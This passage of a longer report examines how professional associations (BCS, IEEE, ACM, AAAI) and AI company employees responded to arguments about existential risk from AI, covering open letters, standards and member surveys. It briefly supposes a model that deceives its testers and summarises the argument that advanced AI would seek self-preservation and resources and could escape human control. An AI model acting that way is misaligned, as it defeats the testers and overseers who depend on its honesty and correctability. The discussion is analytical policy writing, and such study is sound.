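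Fortune's report on the OpenAI letter introduced the signatories by mentioning Geoffrey Hinton, two other AI researchers and the former employees, whose names helped make the letter news. The lawyers noticed that two state officials already had the power to act, and gave them a reason to do so that did not depend on predictions about AGI. This contribution relied on legal skill rather than access, and computer scientists would have found it much harder to make.

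Lawyers are probably best placed to reach other lawyers. Radzaj suggests that they press their local law society or bar association for AI training, which would reach future judges and legislators as well as practitioners. His appeal appeared on forums for people already interested in AI safety, where few of his colleagues were likely to see it.

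## The British computing society's 2023 letter against fears of extinction

Unlike the doctors' and lawyers' associations, Britain's association for computing took a position on human extinction. On 18 July 2023 BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), published an open letter declaring that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity". BCS has about 70,000 members.

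### Three sentences and 1,374 signatures

In its three-sentence letter, BCS denied that AI threatens humanity's existence and predicted that it would be "a transformative force for good" if critical decisions about it were made correctly. BCS proposed that the UK help lead the way in setting professional and technical standards, supported by a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation". "Coded in Britain", it said, could then become a byword for ethical AI.

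BCS wrote the letter to counter what it called "AI doom", meaning the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk*. It began inviting signatures on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, and addressed the letter to government and industry. The British government was then preparing to host the first global AI safety summit in the autumn.

BCS's *The future of AI* reports that 1,374 people had signed by 14 July and names some of them. They include Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs Stemettes, a group that encourages girls into science and technology; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; Polly Curtis, head of the think tank Demos; and Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh. Most signatories were based in the UK, according to *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023). The Independent's *AI will not wipe us out* reports that some did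 not work specifically on AI.

None of the letter's signatories ran a major AI company, as the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* pointed out, whereas the heads of three such companies had signed the extinction statement. The letter's signatories therefore knew less about unreleased systems, but they also had less to gain from making AI sound powerful.

### Why BCS rejected a pause

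BCS had already answered the pause letter that spring in *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, which gave the views of its Fellows Technical Advisory Group, a committee of more than 20 senior members. The group's main objection was that a pause would be "asymmetric", because some companies, criminals and governments would carry on and gain an advantage. Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, doubted that everyone would obey "when the rewards for breaking an embargo are so rich", according to Business Biscuit's *An AI 'pause' will hand advantage to bad actors*.

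This objection is serious, and no company did pause. But it also applies to the code of conduct the fellows propose, which would hardly deter a laboratory willing to break an embargo.

The fellows also argued that a pause would delay work on disease and climate change. But they wrongly described the pause letter as a call to pause "all AI research and development", when it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

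The fellows' last reason was that the danger was remote. They thought language models captured relationships between words but not between meanings, and they called the idea that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six months, or even six years, "somewhat misleading". That forecast runs to 2029 and could still prove right. But they also doubted that the rapid progress would continue, and language models have since beaten doctors in some tests of diagnosis.

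The fellows wanted independent audits, warning labels, professional registration and "sandboxes" (where developers test products under a regulator's supervision) instead of a pause. They conceded that accredited audits could not start until international standards were ready, which would take at least another 12 to 18 months. Supporters of a pause could have cited that delay as a reason for one.

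### Whether standards rule out extinction

The letter contains no evidence. PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good'* criticized the letter for offering nothing concrete to support its claims and called it "more like a memo". BCS does not seem to have answered this criticism publicly. The *Statement on AI Risk* is even shorter and also contains no evidence, but its claim is easier to defend because a risk can deserve priority even if it is unlikely. Denying a risk outright requires showing that it is negligible.

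BCS's reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. Professional standards, a code of conduct and regulation would lead people to make the right decisions about AI.
2. If people make the right decisions, AI will be a force for good.
3. Therefore AI is not an existential threat.

The letter's conclusion doesn't follow without two more premises: that people will adopt the standards, and that the standards are enough to control the most capable systems. BCS was campaigning for the standards because Britain did not yet have them. The word "if" in the letter's first sentence also leaves open what happens when people decide badly. Standards can reduce a risk without eliminating it, as licences for pilots and mechanics do in aviation.

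In a later interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, before the summit, Parmar distinguished misuse and careless design from a third group of risks, in which developers act in good faith and ask the key questions, but gaps in their knowledge lead a system to behave in ways they did not anticipate. Much of the fear about misaligned AGI concerns this kind of failure. Standards would struggle to remove the risk because they can only require engineers to use the best control methods that already exist.

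Parmar's other reassurance, given at a BCS discussion, was that a person would always be there to switch off the computer. Penketh also recorded a partial dissent there from Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who defended the pause letter's concerns but not the pause itself. Pouget worried that if people came to trust AI too quickly, they would get used to it and oversee it less.

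The letter is easier to defend as a claim only about the AI of 2023. Richard Carter, a signatory who had founded a cybersecurity company, told the BBC that "we're just not in any kind of a position" where extinction was feasible. Such a claim is compatible with warnings about future systems, but few readers would have taken the letter that way.

BCS could also have argued only about priorities. At the same discussion, Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the advisory group, cited a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which, he said, a change to an algorithm led to over a thousand children entering foster care. He wanted attention on harm that AI can already do. Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have made similar arguments, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes Mitchell's among others.

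### Whom the letter represented

The signatures cannot support Parmar's claim that the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" in a nightmare ending. Anyone could sign, and even if all 1,374 signatories had belonged to BCS, they would have made up about 2 per cent of its members. Of the 55 names that BCS published in July, 25 appear with a BCS fellowship, membership or office, including the chief executive and the chairs of its council, its AI group and its ethics group. The 55 were selected, so the proportion among all signatories may be quite different.

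Members do not appear to have voted on the letter. BCS's announcement describes an invitation to sign and mentions no ballot or earlier survey of members. Penketh attributes the letter to the Fellows Technical Advisory Group and then writes that "BCS believes AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The committee's judgement became the association's view, and the signatures made it look as if the whole occupation shared it.

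It is also unclear what each signatory meant to endorse. The introduction to BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* states that people who sign agree that the UK can help lead on international standards. The claim about extinction appears below, in the letter itself. Hema Purohit, one of the signatories, told the BBC that a motive for signing was the need for rules on testing and governance. Someone who wanted such rules but had no firm view on extinction might well have signed.

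In August 2023, a month after publishing the letter, BCS sent an online questionnaire to all its UK members and received 1,304 replies. *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, the BCS report on the survey, includes questions about ethics at work, company policies and the government's role, but none about extinction, so it doesn't show whether members agreed with the letter's first sentence. The letter's proposal on standards was probably popular with members, since 88 per cent of those who replied thought it important for the UK to lead on global ethical standards.

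Expertise in computing is not the same as expertise in catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This doesn't prove that knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. But it is a reason to ask what the signatories had read on the subject when deciding whether their number counts as evidence.

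### What the charter and charity law allow

BCS's purpose under its royal charter is to promote the education and practice of computing "for the benefit of the public". It is a registered charity in England and Wales and in Scotland. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets them campaign for a change in law or policy if the change would advance their charitable purposes. They must not support a political party or make political activity their only activity.

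These rules left BCS free to take either side on extinction. It could have argued that a moratorium on superintelligence would protect the public from dangerous computing, just as it argued that standards would. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* reported that, before the 2024 general election, BCS demanded that "whoever comes to power this summer" create a public register of technology leaders and remove unethical ones. But telling members to vote for the party that promised such a register would have broken the rules.

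The commission also expects campaign material to be accurate and to have a legitimate evidence base. A forecast about future AI is hard to check against that standard, but BCS could have defended the letter more easily if it had published its reasons alongside it. Because a charity must benefit the public, it cannot campaign mainly to raise its members' status or pay, so BCS has to justify registration as protection for everyone else.

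### Chartered status as a remedy

BCS awards chartered status to computing professionals who meet its standards of competence and ethics. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, it asks the government to require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, "ideally Chartered". Such a requirement would bring BCS more members and income. BCS also offers AI courses and, in a notice about senior appointments, said it was building its position as "the professional home of AI".

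BCS also has competitors. The Institute of Science and Technology's *Professional Accreditation Framework for AI Practitioners* (2024) set up a separate register for the same people. In Abbott's terms, AI work is a vacant jurisdiction, and BCS is trying to occupy it before anyone else does.

This interest may have made the letter's first sentence attractive. Registering engineers is a sensible response if AI is an ordinary engineering hazard, but looks inadequate if nobody can reliably control a future system. This is only a possible motive, and an association that wanted licences could equally have exaggerated the danger.

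The public-interest case is a good one. In the Horizon scandal, which BCS cites, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers because faulty software showed money missing from their accounts. A professional who knew of such faults would have a duty under a code of conduct to report them, and could lose chartered status for staying silent. BCS's ethics survey suggests that many need more support to speak up. It found that 19 per cent had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. BCS gives the figure as "about a third" because it also counts the 12 per cent who were unsure. Among those who answered a question about their employer's response, 41 per cent had received no support, and 13 per cent of that group reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their jobs.

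The public seems to agree. Global Government Forum's *UK public sector IT professionals should be held to same high standards* (2025) reports that in a YouGov poll of over 2,000 adults for BCS, 82 per cent thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. The reported figures do not show whether people would still agree if registration made services slower or more expensive.

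Suppose an engineer at a British AI company finds that a new model deceives its testers, and her manager orders her to release it anyway. If the law required both of them to be registered, she could refuse and report him, and he might lose the right to do the job. If registration were voluntary, he could give the task to someone unregistered. Even compulsory registration in Britain would not cover OpenAI's staff in California, and it would help only if somebody noticed the deception. Chartered status could therefore reduce the catastrophic risk from negligence or pressure at work, but much less of the risk from not knowing how to control a system.

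### BCS's position from the summit to 2026

At the government's summit in November 2023, the participating countries declared that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Parmar welcomed the declaration as more positive than many had expected, and called disinformation "more pressing than speculation about existential risk", according to Business Biscuit. This was milder than the letter, because calling existential risk less pressing does not deny that it is real.

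BCS then put most of its effort into registration, and had some success. In September 2025 the government published a plan to establish a profession of AI assurance, whose members would follow a code of ethics and check whether AI systems are trustworthy. BCS said the plan reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. It doesn't credit the 2023 letter, and the government had other advisers.

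In April 2026, BCS told Parliament in its *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (2026) that AI now matters to society as much as medicine, law and engineering do, and that the people who build and manage it should face equivalent registration. The submission did not mention catastrophic risk, but the committee had asked about business and jobs. On 24 September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still calling on the industry to "professionalise" so that the public could have confidence in AI's safety (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

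A day earlier, the Alan Turing Institute, BCS's partner in an alliance on standards for data scientists, had said there was a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems would emerge within five years and warned that humans could lose control of them, according to NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*. BCS has published no comparable warning and has not withdrawn its letter. In July 2026, its website was still collecting signatures under the original wording.

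## IEEE, ACM and AAAI: standards, principles and member surveys

BCS took a position on human extinction in three sentences, but three other societies for engineers and computing specialists have used slower methods. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has over 400,000 members, writes technical standards. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), with about 100,000 members, leaves AI policy to committees that publish principles. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, has twice convened panels on the future of the field and surveyed its community.

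### The superintelligence chapter that IEEE dropped

In December 2016, more than six years before the pause letter, IEEE published the first draft of an ethics guide for designers of autonomous systems. One of the draft's eight chapters covered the "safety and beneficence" of AGI and superintelligence. It was seven pages long, while the chapter on autonomous weapons was twelve.

The second draft, a year later, kept the chapter. The summary of that draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, describes how several hundred participants from six continents identified "issues" and matched them with "candidate recommendations". According to the outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017), the chapter starts with systems that act with greater autonomy across a wider variety of domains, which the drafters worried would make unintended behaviour more dangerous. This is the basic argument about misalignment,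 and it appeared under the name of the world's largest engineering society.

IEEE then invited the public to comment. According to its *EADv2 Feedback*, IEEE posted every submission as received, changing only the font and spacing. Outsiders could therefore read the objections but could not tell which ones changed the text.

The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* is almost 300 pages long and opens with a chapter called "From Principles to Practice". It has chapters on well-being, personal data, policy and law, but none on AGI or superintelligence. The chapter on autonomous weapons is gone too. The editors may have wanted to keep to advice that engineers could already apply, as the opening chapter's title suggests. IEEE's main text on AI ethics therefore had no chapter on AGI or superintelligence when the open letters of 2023 put the subject in the news.

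### How IEEE 7000 became a standard

The ethics project also led to a series of standards. The first to be proposed, IEEE 7000, describes how an organisation can build ethical values into a system while designing it. It went through the same stages as any other IEEE standard:

1. Proposal. Supporters file a request that states what the standard will cover and why anyone needs it. IEEE's standards board approved this one in 2016.
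2. Working group. Volunteers write the text, and anyone with an interest in the subject may join them. For IEEE 7000 this took most of five years.
3. Ballot. A separate group of voters forms, and IEEE limits the share that any one interest, such as producers or users, may have in it. At least 75 per cent must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no must approve. The working group has to answer the comments, and voters see the revised text again.
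4. Publication and revision. IEEE published the standard in 2021. A standard becomes inactive after ten years unless IEEE revises it, so this one is due for revision by 2031.

Suppose a company wants to sell a talking companion for old people who live alone. Under IEEE 7000, it would ask the future users, their families and their carers what matters to them, rank these values, and turn them into requirements. One privacy requirement might be that relatives cannot listen in without consent. The company would also record these choices.

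IEEE 7000 governs only the development process, so a company could follow every step and still build something most people dislike. For the same reason, the standard offers little protection against loss of control, though it could make a developer record that risk if someone raised it during consultation.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

IEEE 7000 is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding by contract. If a health ministry requires the standard, for example, a supplier that ignores it is in breach. In 2025 IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard to help governments buy AI systems, and public buyers can attach conditions to a great deal of spending.

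Courts can also give a standard some weight. The American Bar Association's Resolution 604 would excuse an organisation that took "reasonable measures" to prevent harm, and a judge deciding what was reasonable may consult the industry standard.

Legislation is the strongest route. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements if its maker followed "harmonised" standards, which the EU lists officially. Only three European standards bodies can write those, so following an IEEE standard doesn't earn that presumption unless one of them adopts it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, which helps with buyers abroad but doesn't satisfy this rule. Legislators who wanted to require proof of control over very capable AI would first need somebody to write a standard they could refer to.

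### Who pays the people who write standards

In most IEEE working groups, members take part as individuals and should use their own judgement, whatever their employer prefers. But a large company can count five years of meetings as part of an engineer's job, whereas a university lecturer or charity worker may have to attend in the evening.

The ballot rules correct this only partly. They limit how many votes producers have, but the people who draft the text settle most of the wording before the ballot. A consultant paid by producers may also register under a different interest. A minority can also block a text. If 80 people vote yes or no, 60 must approve, so 21 no votes are enough. More often, the working group probably softens a clause to win over some of those opponents.

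Excluding company staff from working groups would be worse, since they know what is feasible and their employers would ignore a standard written without them. The conflict of interest is greater than usual for the most advanced AI, because few people outside a handful of companies have trained such a system. A working group on controlling one would depend on the staff of the companies it meant to restrain.

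### ACM's committees and their principles

Small volunteer committees, one for the United States and one for Europe, write ACM's AI principles under its Technology Policy Council. The statements carry the committees' names, and ACM's members do not vote on them. In November 2022, the two committees issued nine principles for algorithmic systems that make or recommend decisions about people (ACM, 2022). The principles include competence, minimal harm, security and transparency.

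*GenAI* (2023), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), dates the next set of principles to 27 June 2023, four weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*. The set has eight principles for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The first concerns limits on use. Baker Botts' *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI* summarises it as saying that providers should assess the risks and consider a scale from minimal to unacceptable. A system that could cause a catastrophe would presumably belong at the top of the scale, but the committees were concerned with existing products.

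Jeanna Matthews, who helped write the principles, explained the reasoning behind them in BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023). She said that people who ask ChatGPT for a poem, or for smooth sentences on a subject they know well, can catch the errors themselves, but that other uses carry enough risk to need regulation. The article came out the day before the BCS letter, and its headline attributes the work of a few volunteers to the whole association.

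The American committee was most convincing on the narrower subject of AI detectors. In a statement described by ACM, it declared that nobody can reliably identify text and images from generative AI, and asked institutions not to install detection software. The statement was partly meant to add "a voice of technical expertise to the moral panic". A university about to accuse students of cheating could act on it immediately, and a computer scientist can test the claim quickly.

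### A code of ethics without a licence

ACM's code of ethics, last revised in 2018, is stricter than either set of principles. Under the code, members should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must reassess it frequently, "or it should not be deployed". Developers of large language models regularly discover abilities they had not predicted, so a member who applied this clause literally would have to object to many launches.

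Anyone can report a breach of ACM's code of ethics to its Committee on Professional Ethics, and the association can reprimand, suspend or expel the member. An expelled programmer loses some journals, conferences and standing among colleagues but can keep working, whereas a doctor struck off by the General Medical Council cannot practise. ACM's code does not apply to programmers who never joined.

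ACM is partly responsible for that weakness. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and in 1999 ACM's council opposed licensing as premature, arguing that it would not make software safer. The IEEE Computer Society disagreed and helped to write a licensing examination. The American examining body introduced it in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers did not ask for the licence, so few people had a reason to take the examination.

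ACM's 1999 argument poses a problem for BCS's campaign to register AI practitioners, because no examination can test them on methods of controlling advanced AI that nobody has found yet.

### What a licensed engineer may sign

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), by contrast, represents American engineers whom the states have licensed to approve designs, usually by putting a personal seal on them. Its code forbids members to sign documents on subjects they are not competent in, or documents not prepared under their direction and control.

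This rule applies readily to engineers who use AI. In 2024, NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had produced design documents with AI drafting tools and checked them too lightly. The documents left out required safety features. The board objected to the engineer's lack of control over the work, not to the use of AI itself. Doctors' associations similarly want a physician to review what the software recommends.

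It is harder to say whether an engineer may sign off the AI system itself. NSPE has argued that licensed engineers should help certify self-driving cars as safe. A car has a limited job and can be tested on the road, whereas a general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and nobody can trace in advance how it will respond to all of them. An engineer who took the NSPE code seriously would probably have to refuse to put her seal on such a model. A law requiring a seal before release would either stop the release or turn the seal into a formality.

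Most American states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers and do not offer their services to the public. Staff at AI companies therefore rarely need a licence, even where one exists for their field.

### AAAI's panel of 2008–09

AAAI considered the loss of human control over AI long before IEEE or ACM did, and found little to worry about. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. They were to review concerns about control, including an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. One of the panel's three focus groups covered the pace of progress, control and guidelines.

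Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California. Selman explains in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that the organisers modelled the meeting on one held in 1975, where biologists agreed on safety precautions for experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms. The AI researchers imposed no comparable precautions on their own work.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Members suggested telling the public how unlikely such "radical outcomes" were, but they also favoured more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The interim report gives more of the panel's conclusions than of its reasons, so readers who disagreed had few arguments to respond to.

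By the time he wrote his slides, Selman thought the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. In 2009, warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Progress had since accelerated, mainly, he said, because machine perception was starting to work.

### The panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 researchers for a second panel, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics. Its report, AAAI (2025), treats loss of control as a serious subject. The chapter on ethics and safety presents the argument that advanced AI is likely to be misaligned, and that almost any objective would give it reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The chapter includes early signs that AI is "escaping human control" among its research questions, and concludes that the technical and regulatory means of dealing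 with AI's risks are lacking.

The chapter also attributes the field's earlier reluctance to several AI "winters", when money and respect vanished after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers. If this is right, the confidence of 2009 was partly a professional habit, which makes it poor evidence about the risk.

Seven people served on both panels, including Horvitz and Selman. The second panel also had new members with strong views, so those seven didn't necessarily change their minds. Stuart Russell, who has warned about misaligned AI for years, co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, and Yoshua Bengio contributed to the one on AGI. Rossi picked the panel, and another president might have picked a more sceptical one. According to the report, its findings are the panel members' opinions and do not bind their employers.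 No member of the panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

### What the 2025 survey asked and found

The panel also surveyed what it called the AAAI community and received 475 replies. About 20 per cent came from students. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

The table's figure on neural networks comes from RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), and the other three figures on AGI come from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The last three rows come from the report's chapter on ethics and safety.

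| Subject | Answer |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76 per cent: unlikely or very unlikely |
| Neural networks alone are enough for AGI | 84 per cent: no |
| AGI that private companies develop should be under public control | 82 per cent: yes |
| Halting research until safety mechanisms exist | 70 per cent: opposed |
| Most pressing ethical challenges | 75 per cent: misinformation; 59 per cent: privacy |
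| Regulation as a key strategy for safety | 61 per cent: yes |
| Researchers on short-term and long-term risks should coordinate better | 56 per cent: yes |

The result on halting research is the one most likely to be cited in arguments about a moratorium, and it depends heavily on the wording. RTInsights describes the condition as a halt to AGI research until there are methods for "fully controlling" the systems. This is a very demanding condition, since engineers do not fully control ordinary software either. RTInsights adds that the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, so someone who feared AGI but expected other countries to carry on would have been counted among the opponents. The 70 per cent figure also leaves a surprisingly large minority, up to 30 per cent, who did not reject a complete halt in their own field.

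Researchers answer differently when the wording is milder. In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said that it should. A researcher could consistently oppose both a halt to AI development and development at full speed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, more than three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about self-preservation that AAAI's own report presents.

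Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who sat on both panels, has made the same point about wording from the sceptical side. AI Impacts, a research group, had asked researchers to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half of those who answered said 5 per cent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objects that asking the question promotes the idea of an existential threat. He was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take part, and he declined. A survey on extinction can lose sceptics in this way, and one on the future of AI research may equally lose people who think the research should stop.

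### How far 475 volunteers can speak for the field

AAAI's respondents chose whether to reply to the survey and then which topics to answer on. The chapter on robots and other embodied AI, which includes a warning about this self-selection bias, had answers from 31 per cent of them. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, so about a third of the 475 respondents probably answered its questions. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the result on scaling as 76 per cent "of 475 respondents", but fewer people probably answered that question.

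If 160 people also answered on AGI, the 70 per cent against a halt would be 112 people. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but that calculation does not apply here because the people who replied were not a random sample. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers oppose a halt and that many doubt present methods will lead to AGI. It cannot show that 70 per cent of AAAI's members oppose one, let alone 70 per cent of the field.

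Even with a perfect sample, the survey would show opinion at only one date. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". Respondents could have judged only models available by early 2025. If Kautz is right, some of them had older models in mind, and the answers on scaling deserve less weight in October 2026 than they did on publication.

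The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) instead held roundtables with researchers, starting at AAAI's conference in February and March 2025, and drew on them for its report *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). In a discussion, a participant can explain that she opposes a halt only because China would not join. But the consortium attributes the report's ideas to its authors alone, so readers cannot tell how many participants shared them.

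AAAI has followed up its report with a series of discussions on selected chapters. In the first, AIhub's video *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (December 2025), members of the report team debate the development of AGI. To learn what its members think about a moratorium, AAAI could ask a random sample of them separately whether a halt would be desirable if everyone observed it and whether anyone could enforce it.

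## AI company staff and the 2026 letter on pacing development

Only 19 per cent of respondents to AAAI's survey worked in corporate research, so it revealed little about opinion inside the companies that build the most capable AI. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of those companies published a statement. They wanted governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case that became necessary.

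### The request and the signatures

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the letter's signatories feared that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

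The statement doesn't specify the tools, some of which would have to show each party to an agreement that the others were keeping it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. The research suggests that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a company reports enough detail, so an inspector might rerun a sample of the company's declared work and check whether the results match.

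The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some reporters missed this, as they had missed the limits of the physicians' moratorium in 2023. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) opens with staff urging the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up. The signatories disagreed about whether slowing down would be wise. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be needed.

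The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A few others worked at Microsoft, Amazon and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list also includes staff outside engineering, such as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

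The signatories were a small share of each company's staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's. His figure for Google DeepMind, 1.9 per cent, is less reliable because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared the consequences of signing or never seen it.

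Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, so readers had to take the organisers' word that these people existed and worked where they claimed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described the signatories as "verified", but the reports by CNN, Reuters and Fortune do not explain how anyone checked them. The organisers evidently knew who was behind some of the pseudonyms. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had preferred to print "roon".

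Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Encode campaigns for AI laws and says it helped pass an Illinois act that requires outside audits of AI companies' safety practices. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names both groups as supporters but does not mention any professional association.

### Why AI engineers organise at work

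A statement from ACM or IEEE could have represented more people, but most of their members have never worked on an unreleased frontier model. The signatories' main credential was their jobs at AI companies. A society would also have needed months to approve a text in committee, and it has little power over AI companies because programmers don't need a licence to work.

Staff have more influence over an employer because it needs them to build its products. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the company's employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within days.

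Technology workers had signed pledges and open letters before. More than 50 of them wrote, circulated and verified signatures for a 2016 pledge not to build databases that target people by race or religion, according to the Never Again pledge's *About the pledge organizers*. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

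Unlike these campaigns, *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the government, which does not depend on the signatories' labour. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post thought this would fail because American policy opposes giving international bodies control over important technology. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters very useful because officials know they lack expertise and want credible support before they act. Both could be right if the letter helps officials who are already sympathetic but does not persuade the rest.

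A serious drawback of organising at work is that the employer controls the signatories' pay, their access to information and, for some foreign staff, their right to stay in the country. This control was a much bigger obstacle for the employees who spoke out in 2024 than for the 2026 signatories.

### The right to warn letter of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement for departing staff. According to her report, quoted in Willison (2024), it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. For many, this was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked losing nearly $2 million, according to AIWI.

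In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents then showed his signature on papers that gave the company this power, and some departing employees had only a week to decide, as Gizmodo reported. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, since few would risk millions of dollars to test it.

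Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded on 4 June. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed dangers from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, and argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, they pointed out, and many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

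1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let them raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

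Saunders explains the last and boldest demand in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information. Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing that fact would embarrass the company but hardly help a rival, whereas publishing the model's design would give away a trade secret.

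The signatures show how strong the fear was. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Of the seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. Nanda also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, along with hundreds of other named employees. But signing was much safer in 2026, when the request was to the government and some of the signatories' own bosses had signed, so the later signatures don't show that the same people could have accused their employers of negligence.

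### Whistleblower protection since 2024

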